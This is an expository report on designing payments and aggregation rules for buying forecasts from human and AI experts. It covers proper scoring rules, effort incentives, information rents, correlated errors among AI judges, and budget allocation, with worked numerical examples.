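# Paying experts for forecasts: designing payments and aggregation together for accuracy at low cost

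## What it means to pay experts for a forecast

Economists, statisticians and computer scientists treat buying forecasts as a design problem. The buyer, called the *principal*, needs a probability or an estimate. An *expert* is any person or AI model that holds or can acquire private information about the question. Experts want to be paid, and the principal must decide what to pay for and how to combine several answers into one number. In the usual example, a meteorologist forecasts the chance of rain, and the principal can check the forecast against the next day's weather.

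An expert's private evidence is a *signal*. The expert's belief before seeing it is the *prior*, and the belief afterwards is the *posterior*. The basic theory assumes that experts are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about how much money they expect to make on average.

### The order of events

Luo, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Parametric Prediction from Parametric Agents*, lay out the dealings between principal and experts as a sequence of moves. In its simplest form it runs like this:

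1. The principal announces a payment rule and commits to it.
2. Each expert decides whether to take part and how much work to do.
3. The work produces a signal, which only that expert sees.
4. Each expert sends a report, which need not match what the expert believes.
5. The principal puts the reports through an *aggregation rule*, the formula that turns them into one forecast.
6. The outcome appears.
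7. The principal pays each expert according to the rule.

In the opening round of the full version, the experts state their costs and the principal asks each one for a particular level of effort.

Payments can depend on who was right because the principal makes them after the outcome is known. But the principal has to aggregate the forecasts before then, and so must decide whom to trust without knowing who will be right.

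### Signals, effort and costs

The principal cannot see the expert's signal, so an expert who believes 80% can report 60% or 100%, and will if that pays better. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes this habit among weather forecasters as "hedging" or "playing the system", and notes that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. The payments must therefore satisfy an honesty constraint, which requires that a truthful report earn the expert at least as much, on average, as any other report.

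The principal also can't observe the expert's effort, which economists call moral hazard. If the principal offers a flat fee, the expert can skip the research and send in a plausible number. The payment rule therefore has to make research worth the expert's effort. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2024) studies this problem with a single expert. The principal observes neither the expert's signal nor its accuracy, and can motivate the expert only through payments tied to the eventual truth.

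In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) described an old solution, recalling a 1956 paper about a weatherman who can run experiments at his own expense. The client sells him the business, together with a fair bet on the weather at the prior odds. Every dollar that better information adds is then his, so he runs exactly the experiments the client would choose if the client bore the same costs. McCarthy saw that the weatherman may not be able to afford the purchase. Many schemes cannot use such a sale because they must respect *limited liability*, the rule that an expert never has to pay the principal.

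The third thing the principal cannot see is each expert's cost of being accurate. Theorists summarize this cost as a *cost type*, a number that only the expert knows and that is low for those who can get good information cheaply. This creates a problem of adverse selection, because a low-cost expert would like to pass for a high-cost one and collect the higher fee. The scheme must therefore make it unprofitable to claim a false type, which usually means letting the low-cost expert keep some of the gain. An *information rent* is whatever an expert earns above cost because the principal cannot see cost or effort.

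A scheme is *incentive compatible* if each expert does best by working as asked and reporting truthfully. Because experts can decline, the scheme must also satisfy a *participation constraint*, which requires that each expert expect to gain at least as much by taking part as by staying away.

We can measure how much the principal loses from this secrecy by comparing the outcome with the *first best*, the result the principal could reach if costs, effort and signals were all visible. *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2014) computes the first best as the smallest possible sum of estimation error and effort, and shows that a principal who cannot see effort can still attain it. The scheme pays workers no more than their work costs them. But the principal knows in advance how each worker's accuracy rises with effort, and Luo and colleagues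 point out that the workers in the model always report what they found. Hidden effort alone causes no loss under these conditions, but a buyer of forecasts can rarely count on them.

### A naive payment and its repair

Take the honesty constraint alone, with an expert who has already formed a belief. An obvious idea is to pay in proportion to the probability that the expert gave to what then happened. If the expert reports a probability *p* of rain, the principal pays *p* dollars if it rains and 1 − *p* dollars if it does not. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives this as a natural but poor choice, and a line of algebra shows why. Write *b* for what the expert really believes. The expected payment is

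*b* × *p* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) = (1 − *b*) + (2*b* − 1) × *p*.

This is a straight line in *p*. It slopes upward when *b* is above one half, so the best report is 100%, and downward when *b* is below one half, so the best report is 0%. An expert who believes 70% expects 58 cents from reporting 70% and 70 cents from reporting 100%. The same problem arises with more than two outcomes. In Neyman's version with three kinds of weather, a forecaster who believes 70% sunny, 20% cloudy and 10% rainy expects 0.54 from reporting those beliefs and 0.70 from reporting 100% sunny.

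The *quadratic score* repairs this by deducting the squared difference between report and outcome. Let *x* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and pay 1 − (*x* − *p*)² dollars. The expected payment is now

1 − *b*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *b*)*p*² = 1 − *b*(1 − *b*) − (*p* − *b*)².

The report appears only in the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *b* and a loss otherwise. Experts therefore maximize their expected payment only by reporting what they believe, and any other report lowers it by the square of the report's distance from that belief. The expert who believes 70% now expects 79 cents from reporting 70% and 70 cents from reporting 100%.

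Both payments are *scoring rules*, meaning that they depend on the expert's report and on the outcome. A scoring rule is *proper* if experts maximize their expected payment by reporting their true belief, and *strictly proper* if any other report lowers it. The quadratic score is strictly proper, and the naive payment is not proper. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because the expert receives the same amount for any report.

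Brier's original score turns the same idea into a penalty. It adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so zero is perfect and two is the worst possible score. Brier gave an example of ten daily forecasts, with rain on three of the days, that scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

### Two worked cases

In a simple example, an event has a prior probability of 50%. An expert can spend $90 on research to get a "yes" or "no" signal that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the event happens. After a "yes", the expert puts the probability of the event at 80%, and after a "no", at 20%. An expert who does no research stays at 50%. Several experts can do the research, and their signals are independent given the outcome, meaning that once the outcome is fixed, one expert's error carries no information about another's.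 The signals still tend to agree because each is more likely to be right than wrong. Two researchers' signals match 68% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

Suppose the principal pays by the quadratic score on its one-dollar scale. The idle expert does no research, honestly reports 50%, and expects 75 cents. The diligent expert does the research and expects 84 cents. The research costs $90 and raises the expected payment by nine cents, so no sensible expert will do it. Although the rule is strictly proper, the principal receives an honest report that contains no information.

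The other case concerns an unknown quantity, such as next year's sales of a product. The prior is a normal distribution, or bell curve. Each expert's signal is the true value plus a normally distributed error that averages zero and is independent of the other experts' errors. The natural measure of quality is *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error. Higher precision takes more effort. The precisions of the prior and the observations add, so if the prior and the error in each observation both have a variance of one, an expert who has made three observations has an estimate with a precision of four, one from the prior and three from the observations.

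### Why payment and aggregation go together

The payment rule and the aggregation rule should be designed together, because designing either one without considering the other causes problems.

The payment affects how much the principal can learn from the reports. Suppose, for the same yes/no event, that one expert's signal is right 80% of the time and another's only 60%, that the principal does not know which expert is which, and that the two signals disagree. Under the naive payment, one expert says 100% and the other 0%, so the principal can only call it a tie. Under the quadratic score, the better-informed expert reports 80% and the other 40% if the better-informed expert got the "yes", and they report 20% and 60% if the better-informed expert got the "no". Combined by Bayes' rule, the first pair implies 73% and the second 27%. The naive payment reveals only which side of 50% each expert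 is on, so no aggregation rule can recover how much weight each report should get.

Yet the naive payment can give experts a stronger incentive to do research. In the original example, where every signal is right 80% of the time, research raises an expert's expected payment from 50 cents to 80 cents under the naive rule, but by only nine cents under the quadratic score. So a rule that is bad at drawing out beliefs may still be good at getting experts to work, and the principal can't judge this tradeoff without knowing what the aggregation rule needs.

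Even honest answers can be too thin. Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2014), in *Elicitation for Aggregation*, imagine Alice, who hears an 80% chance of rain from Bob and 10% from Carol. If Bob spent the day studying radar images and Carol glanced out of the window, Alice should lean heavily towards Bob, but the two percentages don't tell her that. The normal case shows the difficulty in numbers. Let the prior mean be zero, and let an expert honestly report a posterior mean of 4. That expert may have made one observation of 8, or three observations that add up to 16. A second expert has made one observation, of 0. Pooling all the evidence gives about 2.7 if the first expert saw one observation and 3.2 if the first expert saw three. To choose between them the principal must have asked, and paid, for a report of confidence as well as an estimate. (The yes/no event escapes this problem. When everyone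 knows the prior and the signals are independent given the outcome, an honest probability already shows how strong the evidence behind it is.)

Aggregation also depends on payment, because an aggregation rule assumes that the experts did the work. In Luo and colleagues' model, the principal cannot see how much effort each expert made, so she weights each report by the effort she asked for. Suppose she pays two experts a flat fee to forecast the yes/no event, and both skip the research and write down 80%. Treating the reports as independent signals, she multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by odds of 4 to 1 and announces a 94% chance, even though neither expert has learned anything about the event. This is why Luo and colleagues say that a principal cannot simply use a standard strictly proper scoring rule, because such a rule promotes truthfulness, while she wants a small prediction error.

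### From weather forecasts to joint design

Forecasters were stating probabilities well before anyone knew how to reward them. Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, traces the practice to W. E. Cooke in Western Australia in 1905. Brier's score followed in 1950, and I. J. Good's logarithmic rule came soon after. McCarthy (1956) stated without proof that the strictly proper scoring rules are exactly those that come from a certain kind of convex function, and Leonard Savage (1971) supplied the form of the result that Neyman uses. Except for McCarthy's weatherman, the experts in this early work acquire their beliefs at no cost. Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, made the cost of learning central. In his model, an expert of unknown ability can buy precision at a constant price per unit, and a planner wants to minimise the sum of planning losses and payments. He found that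 competition between experts is much more valuable to the planner than getting experts to sort themselves by ability. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, scored each report by how well it predicts another person's report, without using the outcome. This approach is now known as *peer prediction*. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2007) addressed aggregation with a scheme that elicits both an estimate and its precision for normal distributions, so that the principal can weight the estimates correctly. In the following decade, Frongillo and colleagues extended this to many other distributions, for experts who already hold their evidence and bear no cost. Cai and colleagues chose workers, tasks and payments together to minimise a weighted sum of error and money. Luo and colleagues designed a mechanism called COPE for experts who have different private costs,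 choose their own unobserved effort and may misreport what they find.

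## Setting the target for accuracy and cost

The principal first has to decide how much accuracy is worth buying. This requires a *loss*, a number that measures how far a forecast was from the truth, and an exchange rate between loss and money. Cai and colleagues minimise expected squared error plus η times expected payments, where η is the extra error the principal would accept to save one dollar.

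Putting a price on error comes to the same thing and is easier to picture. Suppose that, for the yes/no event, the principal must choose a level of preparation between 0 and 1. She loses $3,000 times the squared difference between that level and the outcome (1 or 0), so, as with the quadratic score, her best choice is to set the level equal to her probability. A unit of squared loss then costs her $3,000, η is 1/3,000, and she wants to minimise

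$3,000 × expected loss + expected payments.

The participation constraint sets a lower bound on this total, since expected payments must at least cover the experts' costs. The first best is the smallest total when costs replace payments in the objective. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Buying Opinions*, describe the contract that would reach it if the principal could watch the research. She pays the expert just enough to make doing the research no worse than declining, and nothing if the expert does something else. She therefore pays the cost of the research plus whatever the expert gives up by accepting. In the yes/no example the expert gives up nothing, so the first-best price is $90.

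### How many experts to hire for the yes/no event

A forecaster who honestly reports a probability *p* expects a squared loss of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.16 at 80% or 20%. Two experts' signals agree 68% of the time. When they do, the forecast moves to 94% or 6% and the expected loss falls to 0.055. The other 32% of the time, the signals cancel out and the expected loss is 0.25, so the average is 0.118. The same calculation for three and four experts gives the rest of the table.

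| Experts | Expected loss | Cost of the loss | Saved by the last expert | Cost of research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | $750 | – | $0 | $750 |
| 1 | 0.160 | $480 | $270 | $90 | $570 |
| 2 | 0.118 | $353 | $127 | $180 | $533 |
| 3 | 0.085 | $254 | $99 | $270 | $524 |
| 4 | 0.064 | $192 | $62 | $360 | $552 |

The third and fourth experts cost $90 each. The third saves $99 but the fourth saves only $62, so the best number of experts is three, and the first-best cost is $524. Stopping at two would cost only $9 more.

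Many principals have a fixed budget but no price for errors. For them, Cai and colleagues minimise the error subject to a limit on total effort, which usually leads to the same purchases as setting a price. With $270 to spend, the principal hires three experts. She would also hire three at any price per unit of loss between about $2,730 and $4,370. Below that range, the third expert isn't worth the cost of the research, and above it, a fourth is. The principal can therefore check her budget against the prices it implies. If a unit of loss costs her $10,000, a budget of $270 is too small.

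The correspondence is looser when an additional expert may be useful only in combination with another. Suppose the principal has to guess yes or no, and a wrong guess costs $3,000. Her chance of error is 50% with no expert and 20% with one. It is still 20% with two, because she has to guess at random when they disagree, but it falls to 10.4% with three. Three is again the best number, but a principal who stopped at the first expert who wasn't worth the fee would hire only one. It is therefore safer to compare the total of expected losses and fees for each number of experts.

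### One expert or several

The best number of experts also depends on how each one's cost grows with effort. Suppose the experts observe the unknown quantity with normal errors. Let *t* be the prior's precision, and let *qᵢ* be expert *i*'s effort, measured by the precision it adds. Because precisions add, the expected squared error after combining the signals is 1/(*t* + *Q*), where *Q* is the sum of the efforts. Like Luo and colleagues, we measure money in the same units as loss.

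Suppose that each unit of precision costs expert *i* a constant amount *θᵢ*. The principal wants to minimise

1/(*t* + *Q*) + Σ *θᵢqᵢ*.

The first term depends only on the total precision she buys, so she minimizes cost by buying all of it from the expert with the lowest *θ*. She keeps buying until the reduction in loss from one more unit, about 1/(*t* + *Q*)², equals *θ*. This gives *Q* = 1/√*θ* − *t*, or zero if that is negative. With *t* = 1 and *θ* = 0.04, she buys four units, for a loss of 0.20 and a cost of 0.16. An expert with a *θ* of 0.05 gets no work, despite being only slightly more expensive.

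Now let the cost be ½*θᵢqᵢ*², so that an expert's next unit costs *θᵢqᵢ* and grows dearer with each one supplied. At the best allocation the next unit must cost the same from every expert, or the principal could save by shifting work between them. It must also cost what it is worth:

*θᵢqᵢ* = 1/(*t* + *Q*)².

Each expert's first small amount of effort costs almost nothing, so every expert gets some work, in inverse proportion to *θ*. With *t* = 1 and two experts whose *θ*s are 1/12 and 1/6, the cheaper expert supplies 4/3 units and the other supplies 2/3. The sum of loss and cost is then 0.444, compared with 0.491 if the cheaper expert works alone.

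Most real cases probably lie between these two. An analyst tends to learn less in the tenth hour on a question than in the first, but each new hire also takes time to brief. If even the first unit is costly, the principal hires only the experts whose first unit costs less than it is worth to her. The yes/no event is an extreme case of rising cost. Each expert sells one signal for $90 and can't supply a second at any price, so the principal hires three equally good experts instead of one.

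### Errors that experts share

All of this assumes independent errors, and experts who read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes. Let each expert's error have variance *v*, and let any two experts' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average of *n* errors is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

[*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*] / *n*² = *v*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

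Extra experts shrink only the second part, so the variance of the panel's average never falls below *vr*. Dividing *v* by this variance gives the number of independent experts who would do equally well, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). This effective number never exceeds 1/*r*.

When experts share errors, the best panel is smaller and less accurate. For example, suppose the prior variance and the error variance are both one, and each expert costs 0.02 in units of loss. If errors are independent, the principal should hire six experts and expect a loss of 0.14. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, she should hire four and expect a loss of 0.32, and at a correlation of 0.77, she should hire two and expect a loss of 0.47.

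The last figure comes from AI forecasters. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of people. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But this overstates how much a better choice of experts could achieve, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the unpredictability of the event counts as a shared error. Two forecasters who both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors. The models are also old, and they worked only from the text of each question.

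Tasks with an agreed answer avoid the coin problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The mean correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five judges are already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Error correlations there averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family helps more than a new prompt. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports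 that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate the shared errors.

A low effective number isn't enough to determine whether a panel is worth having. The best single judge matched or beat the whole panel on all three of Kohli's datasets of sentence pairs, whereas the panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members. Much depends on how much better the best judge is than the others, and on whether the principal can identify that judge in advance.

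*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on how to compose a forecasting panel. It compares every way of dividing five forecasts per question among five models, with at most three from any one model. The best team took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts were the least like the others'. Leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. These are small differences on 113 questions, and the same questions were used to select the team and to score it. The comparison also treats every forecast as equally expensive, so a principal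 paying different prices for different models would have to compare the gain per dollar.

Repeated forecasts from the same model can be worth buying if they are cheap. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the average of ten forecasts had a substantially better Brier score than one picked at random, because averaging reduces the randomness in a model's output. Averaging does not correct errors that the model makes every time.

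### Dividing a budget among sources that are not strategic

Some recent work leaves out incentives and studies only how to divide a budget among sources that charge known prices and report honestly. In *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider a principal who wants quality scores for many AI-written answers and can buy them from several AI judges. A judge charges *c* per score, and its scores for a given answer vary around the true value with variance *σ*². One dollar buys 1/*c* scores, each with precision 1/*σ*², so it buys 1/(*cσ*²) units of precision. The best plan applies the constant-cost result to each answer separately, spending all the money for that answer on the judge with the lowest *cσ*². For example, a judge that charges $3 and has a variance of 1 is a better choice than one that charges $1 and has a variance of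 4.

To minimise the total squared error, the principal should spend on each answer in proportion to the square root of its lowest *cσ*², so a harder answer, with a figure four times as high, gets twice the money. Since the principal doesn't know the variances, the algorithm starts with a trial phase in which it buys a few scores from every judge on every answer. It adds a safety margin to each estimated spread, in case a few similar scores make a judge look more consistent than it is, and then divides the rest of the budget using the square-root rule. With a large enough budget, this does almost as well as knowing the variances from the start.

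The plan relies on errors averaging out. Lee and colleagues note that a judge run without randomness may return the same score every time, and that if every judge has a lasting bias of unknown size, the scores may not be enough to recover the truth. If a judge repeats an error, the case for using a single supplier also fails. Each further score from that judge adds less precision than the last, so the marginal cost of precision rises, and the principal does better to spread her money across several judges.

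Bias is easier to handle when its form is known. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) gives the example of a planner with $1,000 who wants the average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. An urban clinic charges $1 per measurement, but 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2, and its patients match the state. The best plan buys 152 urban and 424 rural measurements, averages the active and inactive patients separately, and weights the two averages at 25% and 75%. This gives a more accurate estimate than spending the whole budget at one clinic, which would buy 1,000 urban measurements or 500 rural ones.

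Harding and colleagues choose the plan that maximises the *effective sample size*, which is the number of measurements from the right mix that would be equally informative. This is about 529 for the best plan, 500 for the rural clinic alone and 346 for the urban clinic alone. The best plan therefore improves on matching the population by about 6%, but this improvement depends on knowing each clinic's mix and on active people being alike at both clinics.

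A principal may also have a cheap AI rating for every item and enough money to check some of them. Ye (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, adapts Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule for surveys, which takes more samples where answers vary more. Ye's version also accounts for each task's importance and the price of a human label, and it estimates which tasks are difficult as the labels come in. It matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one comparison and 4.5% fewer in another. But if the cheap rating's errors are too large relative to the natural variation in the expensive ratings, the best policy in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) is to buy the expensive rating every time.

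### Why real schemes cost more than the first best

The same information can cost more when experts respond to incentives, but hidden research alone does not necessarily raise the cost. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that a principal who can fine a risk-neutral expert can obtain any research she wants at the first-best cost, even if the expert can walk away after seeing the evidence.

Under limited liability, the principal can't fine experts and can penalise a bad forecast only by withholding a bonus. A bonus large enough to motivate the work may exceed the cost of the work. In the yes/no example, the price of a motivated expert rises from $90 to $240. At that price only the first expert is worth hiring, and the principal's total rises from $524 to $720. The problem is smaller for an expert with good alternatives, because the fee needed to recruit that expert already gives the principal something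 to withhold.

When experts' costs are private, the principal must also pay them information rents. The principal can limit these rents by asking for less work than would be ideal, but this makes the forecast somewhat less accurate. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, their mechanism came within 10% of the first best when the cost per unit of precision was constant and within 3% when it was rising. These percentages are based on everyone's combined gains, so they don't reflect the rent the principal pays, which is a transfer to the experts.

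Risk also adds to the cost. Any payment that rewards accuracy varies with the outcome, and an expert who has done the research and reports 80% will still see the event fail to happen one time in five. Experts who dislike that gamble want extra pay for accepting it, even when the principal can impose fines. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that if these experts can also leave after seeing the evidence, they generally keep a surplus as well, because the principal gives up some rent to expose them to less risk.

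## Choosing the question and an honest payment rule

Once the principal knows what accuracy is worth to her, she has to decide what to ask the experts and how to score their answers. The quadratic score is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules. McCarthy and Savage's theorem describes all of them with a single picture.

### Every honest rule comes from a convex curve

For a yes/no event, an expert's expected payment can be graphed against their belief *b*, which runs from 0 to 1. On the one-dollar scale, the quadratic score pays 91 cents for a report of 70% if the event happens and 51 cents if it doesn't. An expert who believes *b* expects 0.51 + 0.40*b* dollars from this report, which is a straight line. Its height is the payment if the event doesn't happen at the left edge of the graph and the payment if it does at the right edge. Each report has its own line, so a scoring rule gives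 the expert a menu of lines to choose from.

Experts pick the report whose line is highest at their belief. The rule is proper if, at each belief, no line is higher than the honest report's. The tops of the lines then trace a curve *G*(*b*), the expected payment of an honest expert who believes *b*. This curve is always *convex*, meaning that it can sag or run straight but never bulges upward. Each report's line touches the curve at that report and never rises above it, so it is a *supporting line* of the curve, or a tangent wherever the curve is smooth.

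The construction also works in reverse. Choose any smooth convex curve, draw the tangent at the reported probability *p*, and pay the expert the tangent's height at the right or left edge. With *G*′ for the slope of the curve, the payments are

*G*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*G*′(*p*) if the event happens, and

*G*(*p*) − *p* *G*′(*p*) if it does not.

An expert who believes *b* but reports *p* expects a payment equal to the height of that tangent at *b*, which is never more than the height of the curve there. An honest expert expects the height of the curve at *b*. The rule is therefore proper, and it is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches.

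As Neyman points out, the vertical gap between curve and tangent is both the amount an expert expects to lose by reporting *p* while believing *b* and the value of new evidence to an expert whose belief moves from *p* to *b*. In the yes/no example, research raised the expected quadratic score by nine cents, which is the gap between 50% and 80%. The shape of the curve therefore also determines how strongly a rule rewards work.

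The naive payment from the start of the report fails this test. The tops of its lines form a V with its point at 50%. The lines for 0% and 100% run along the two arms, and every other line touches the V only at the point, so an expert whose belief differs from 50% has no reason to choose any of those other lines. But the V is convex, so it gives a proper rule for a coarser question. The principal can ask whether the event is more likely than not and pay a dollar for a correct answer.

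With three or more outcomes, the curve becomes a bowl-shaped surface and the lines become flat planes, but the same argument holds. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the later extensions, ending with Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 version, which covers almost any kind of outcome, including continuous quantities. Like much of the recent literature, the 2025 paper treats scores as penalties, so its curves are upside down compared with the ones here.

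### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

The quadratic score comes from the parabola *G*(*b*) = 1 − *b*(1 − *b*), which is 75 cents high at its lowest point and a dollar high at each edge. Its slope at *p* is 2*p* − 1. Putting this into the two formulas gives

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) = 1 − (1 − *p*)² if the event happens, and

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − *p*(2*p* − 1) = 1 − *p*² if it does not.

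Good's logarithmic rule comes from *G*(*b*) = *b* ln *b* + (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *b*), which is the negative of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The slope at *p* is ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*). Most of the terms cancel, so the payment is the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened, which is ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not.

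The main practical difference is at the edges. The parabola has a finite slope there, but the logarithmic curve becomes vertical, so the closer a tangent touches the curve to one edge, the lower it is at the other, without limit. If an event doesn't happen, having forecast it at 99.9% instead of 99% costs the expert another 1.8 cents under the quadratic rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the score falls from −4.6 to −6.9, and a report of 100% scores minus infinity. Neyman suggests the logarithmic rule for principals who need to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

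Under limited liability, payments can't be negative. Adding a constant to every payment keeps a rule proper, but no constant is large enough for the logarithmic rule, because its penalties are unlimited. The principal can instead accept only reports between 1% and 99% and add 4.61 to each score, but then she can't tell how far beyond those limits a belief lies.

The rules also penalize small errors differently. Under the quadratic score, a report that is ten points too low costs the expert one cent on average, whether the expert believes 60% or 11%. Under the logarithmic rule, the same error costs 0.020 on average at 60% and 0.169 at 11%, about eight times as much. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic payment depends only on the probability the expert gave to the outcome that occurred, and it is essentially the only proper rule with this property. The quadratic score also depends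 on how the expert spread the remaining probability. If the day is sunny, a forecast of 70% sunny and 30% cloudy loses 0.18, while 70% sunny, 15% cloudy and 15% rainy loses 0.135.

Every strictly proper rule ranks a perfect forecaster first, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%, and one forecaster always says 0.01% while another always says 5%. The quadratic score favours the forecaster who says 0.01%, whose error is smaller in percentage points. The logarithmic rule favours the one who says 5%, because it penalises being wrong by a factor of 100 more than being wrong by a factor of five.

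The principal's decision is the best guide to which ranking she should care about. In the preparation example, the quadratic score is the natural choice because the expert's payment falls by a fixed fraction of what the error costs the principal.

### Which summaries she can pay for

When the principal wants a forecast of a quantity, such as next year's sales, she has more questions to choose from because she can ask for different summaries of the expert's belief. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 60% chance of selling 1,000 units and a 40% chance of selling 5,000. The mean of this belief is 2,600 and the median is 1,000. If the principal asks for a "best estimate", the expert will give whichever number has the highest expected payment.

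She can pay directly for either the mean or the median. If she deducts the squared error, the expected deduction is the variance of the expert's belief plus the squared distance between the report and the mean, so the mean is the best report. If she deducts the absolute error, the best report is the median. Raising the report by one unit costs the expert a dollar if sales turn out lower and saves a dollar if they turn out higher, so the expected cost and saving are equal when half the probability lies on each side of the report.

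Other percentiles work the same way. Suppose each unsold unit costs the principal $1 and each missed sale costs her $3. Her best stock level is then the 75th percentile of sales, and she can get the expert to report it by deducting a share of those losses from the fee.

But no payment based on one observed outcome can elicit the variance directly. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, explain this with a test they credit to Osband. If two beliefs have the same best report, that report must also be best for any mixture of them, because the expected payment under a mixture is an average of the expected payments under each belief. Suppose one expert is certain that sales will be 1,000 and another is certain that they will be 5,000. Both beliefs have zero variance, so a payment for variance would have to make "zero" the best report for each expert.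 "Zero" would then also be the best report for an expert who thinks the two figures equally likely, even though the variance of that belief is four million.

Some summaries pass this test and still cannot be elicited. One is the mode, or single most likely value, of a continuous quantity.

The principal can avoid this problem by asking for both the expected value of sales and the expected value of sales squared. She pays a quadratic score on each answer, then subtracts the square of the first from the second to get the variance. The expert who thinks sales are equally likely to be 1,000 or 5,000 reports 3,000 and 13 million, which gives a variance of 4 million. According to *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025), skewness and kurtosis, which describe a distribution's lopsidedness and the weight of its tails, also need this kind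 of indirect approach.

A principal who wants several such summaries can instead pay for the whole distribution. Meteorologists usually do this with the continuous ranked probability score. It applies the quadratic score to the question "will the quantity be below this level?" for every possible level and adds up the results.

If a second, independent observation is available, the principal can ask for the variance alone. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that half the squared difference between two independent draws equals the variance on average, so the principal can score the answer against that figure. This would suit a repeated measurement, but not next year's sales, which will happen only once.

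### When an honest probability says too little

As with Bob and Carol's forecasts of rain, an honest probability may not show how much evidence supports it. In the model of Frongillo and colleagues, an unknown parameter, such as the long-run chance of rain, governs a series of outcomes. Everyone knows the prior for this parameter. Each expert privately sees some number of independent samples, and the principal later observes an outcome of her own and bases the payments on it. She wants the forecast she would make if she had seen all the experts' samples.

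The model uses priors for which two running totals summarize everything an expert has learned. One is a count *n*, which rises by one with each sample, and the other is a sum to which each sample adds a known amount. If the principal can recover both totals from every expert, she can pool their data by subtracting the part of each total that came from the prior and adding up what is left.

A single observed outcome is enough for this if any two sets of totals that give the same forecast of the next outcome also give the same forecast after any further data. This condition holds most simply when every set of totals produces a different forecast. If it fails, no payment rule can work, because when the payment depends on one outcome, the expected payment from each report depends only on the expert's forecast of that outcome. Two experts with the same forecast therefore expect the same payment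 from each report, and no payment rule can separate them by how much data they have seen.

Counts usually meet the condition, because a forecast of a count has a spread as well as a mean. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of a project that collects bird sightings and wants to know how long each volunteer spent watching. In the standard model for counts, a volunteer who expects *m* birds a minute has a forecast variance of *m*(1 + 1/*n*). Two volunteers may both expect four birds, but a variance of 6 implies that *n* is 2 and a variance of 4.5 implies that *n* is 8. The project can announce that someone will count the birds for one minute tomorrow, and pay each volunteer for the expected count and its expected square. It then recovers *n* by dividing the mean by the variance minus the mean. (The formula printed in the paper has plus signs where it needs minus signs.)

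In Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston's scheme for normal distributions, experts show their precision by the size of their bets. The two-number question also works for normal distributions. In the earlier example, an expert reported a mean of 4 after either one observation or three. The variance of that expert's belief is 1/2 after one observation and 1/4 after three, so the expected square is 16.5 or 16.25. From this second answer, the principal knows whether the pooled estimate should be 2.7 (one observation) or 3.2 (three).

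Yes/no outcomes fail the condition because the forecast is a single number. If the prior for the long-run chance of rain is uniform, so that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, each expert in effect starts with one imaginary wet day and one imaginary dry day. An expert who then sees seven wet days in eight counts eight wet and two dry, and reports 80%. Another expert, who has seen one dry day, counts one wet and two dry, and reports 33%. The average of the two reports is 57%. But together the experts have seen seven wet days in nine, which becomes eight in 11, or 73%, when the two imaginary days are included.

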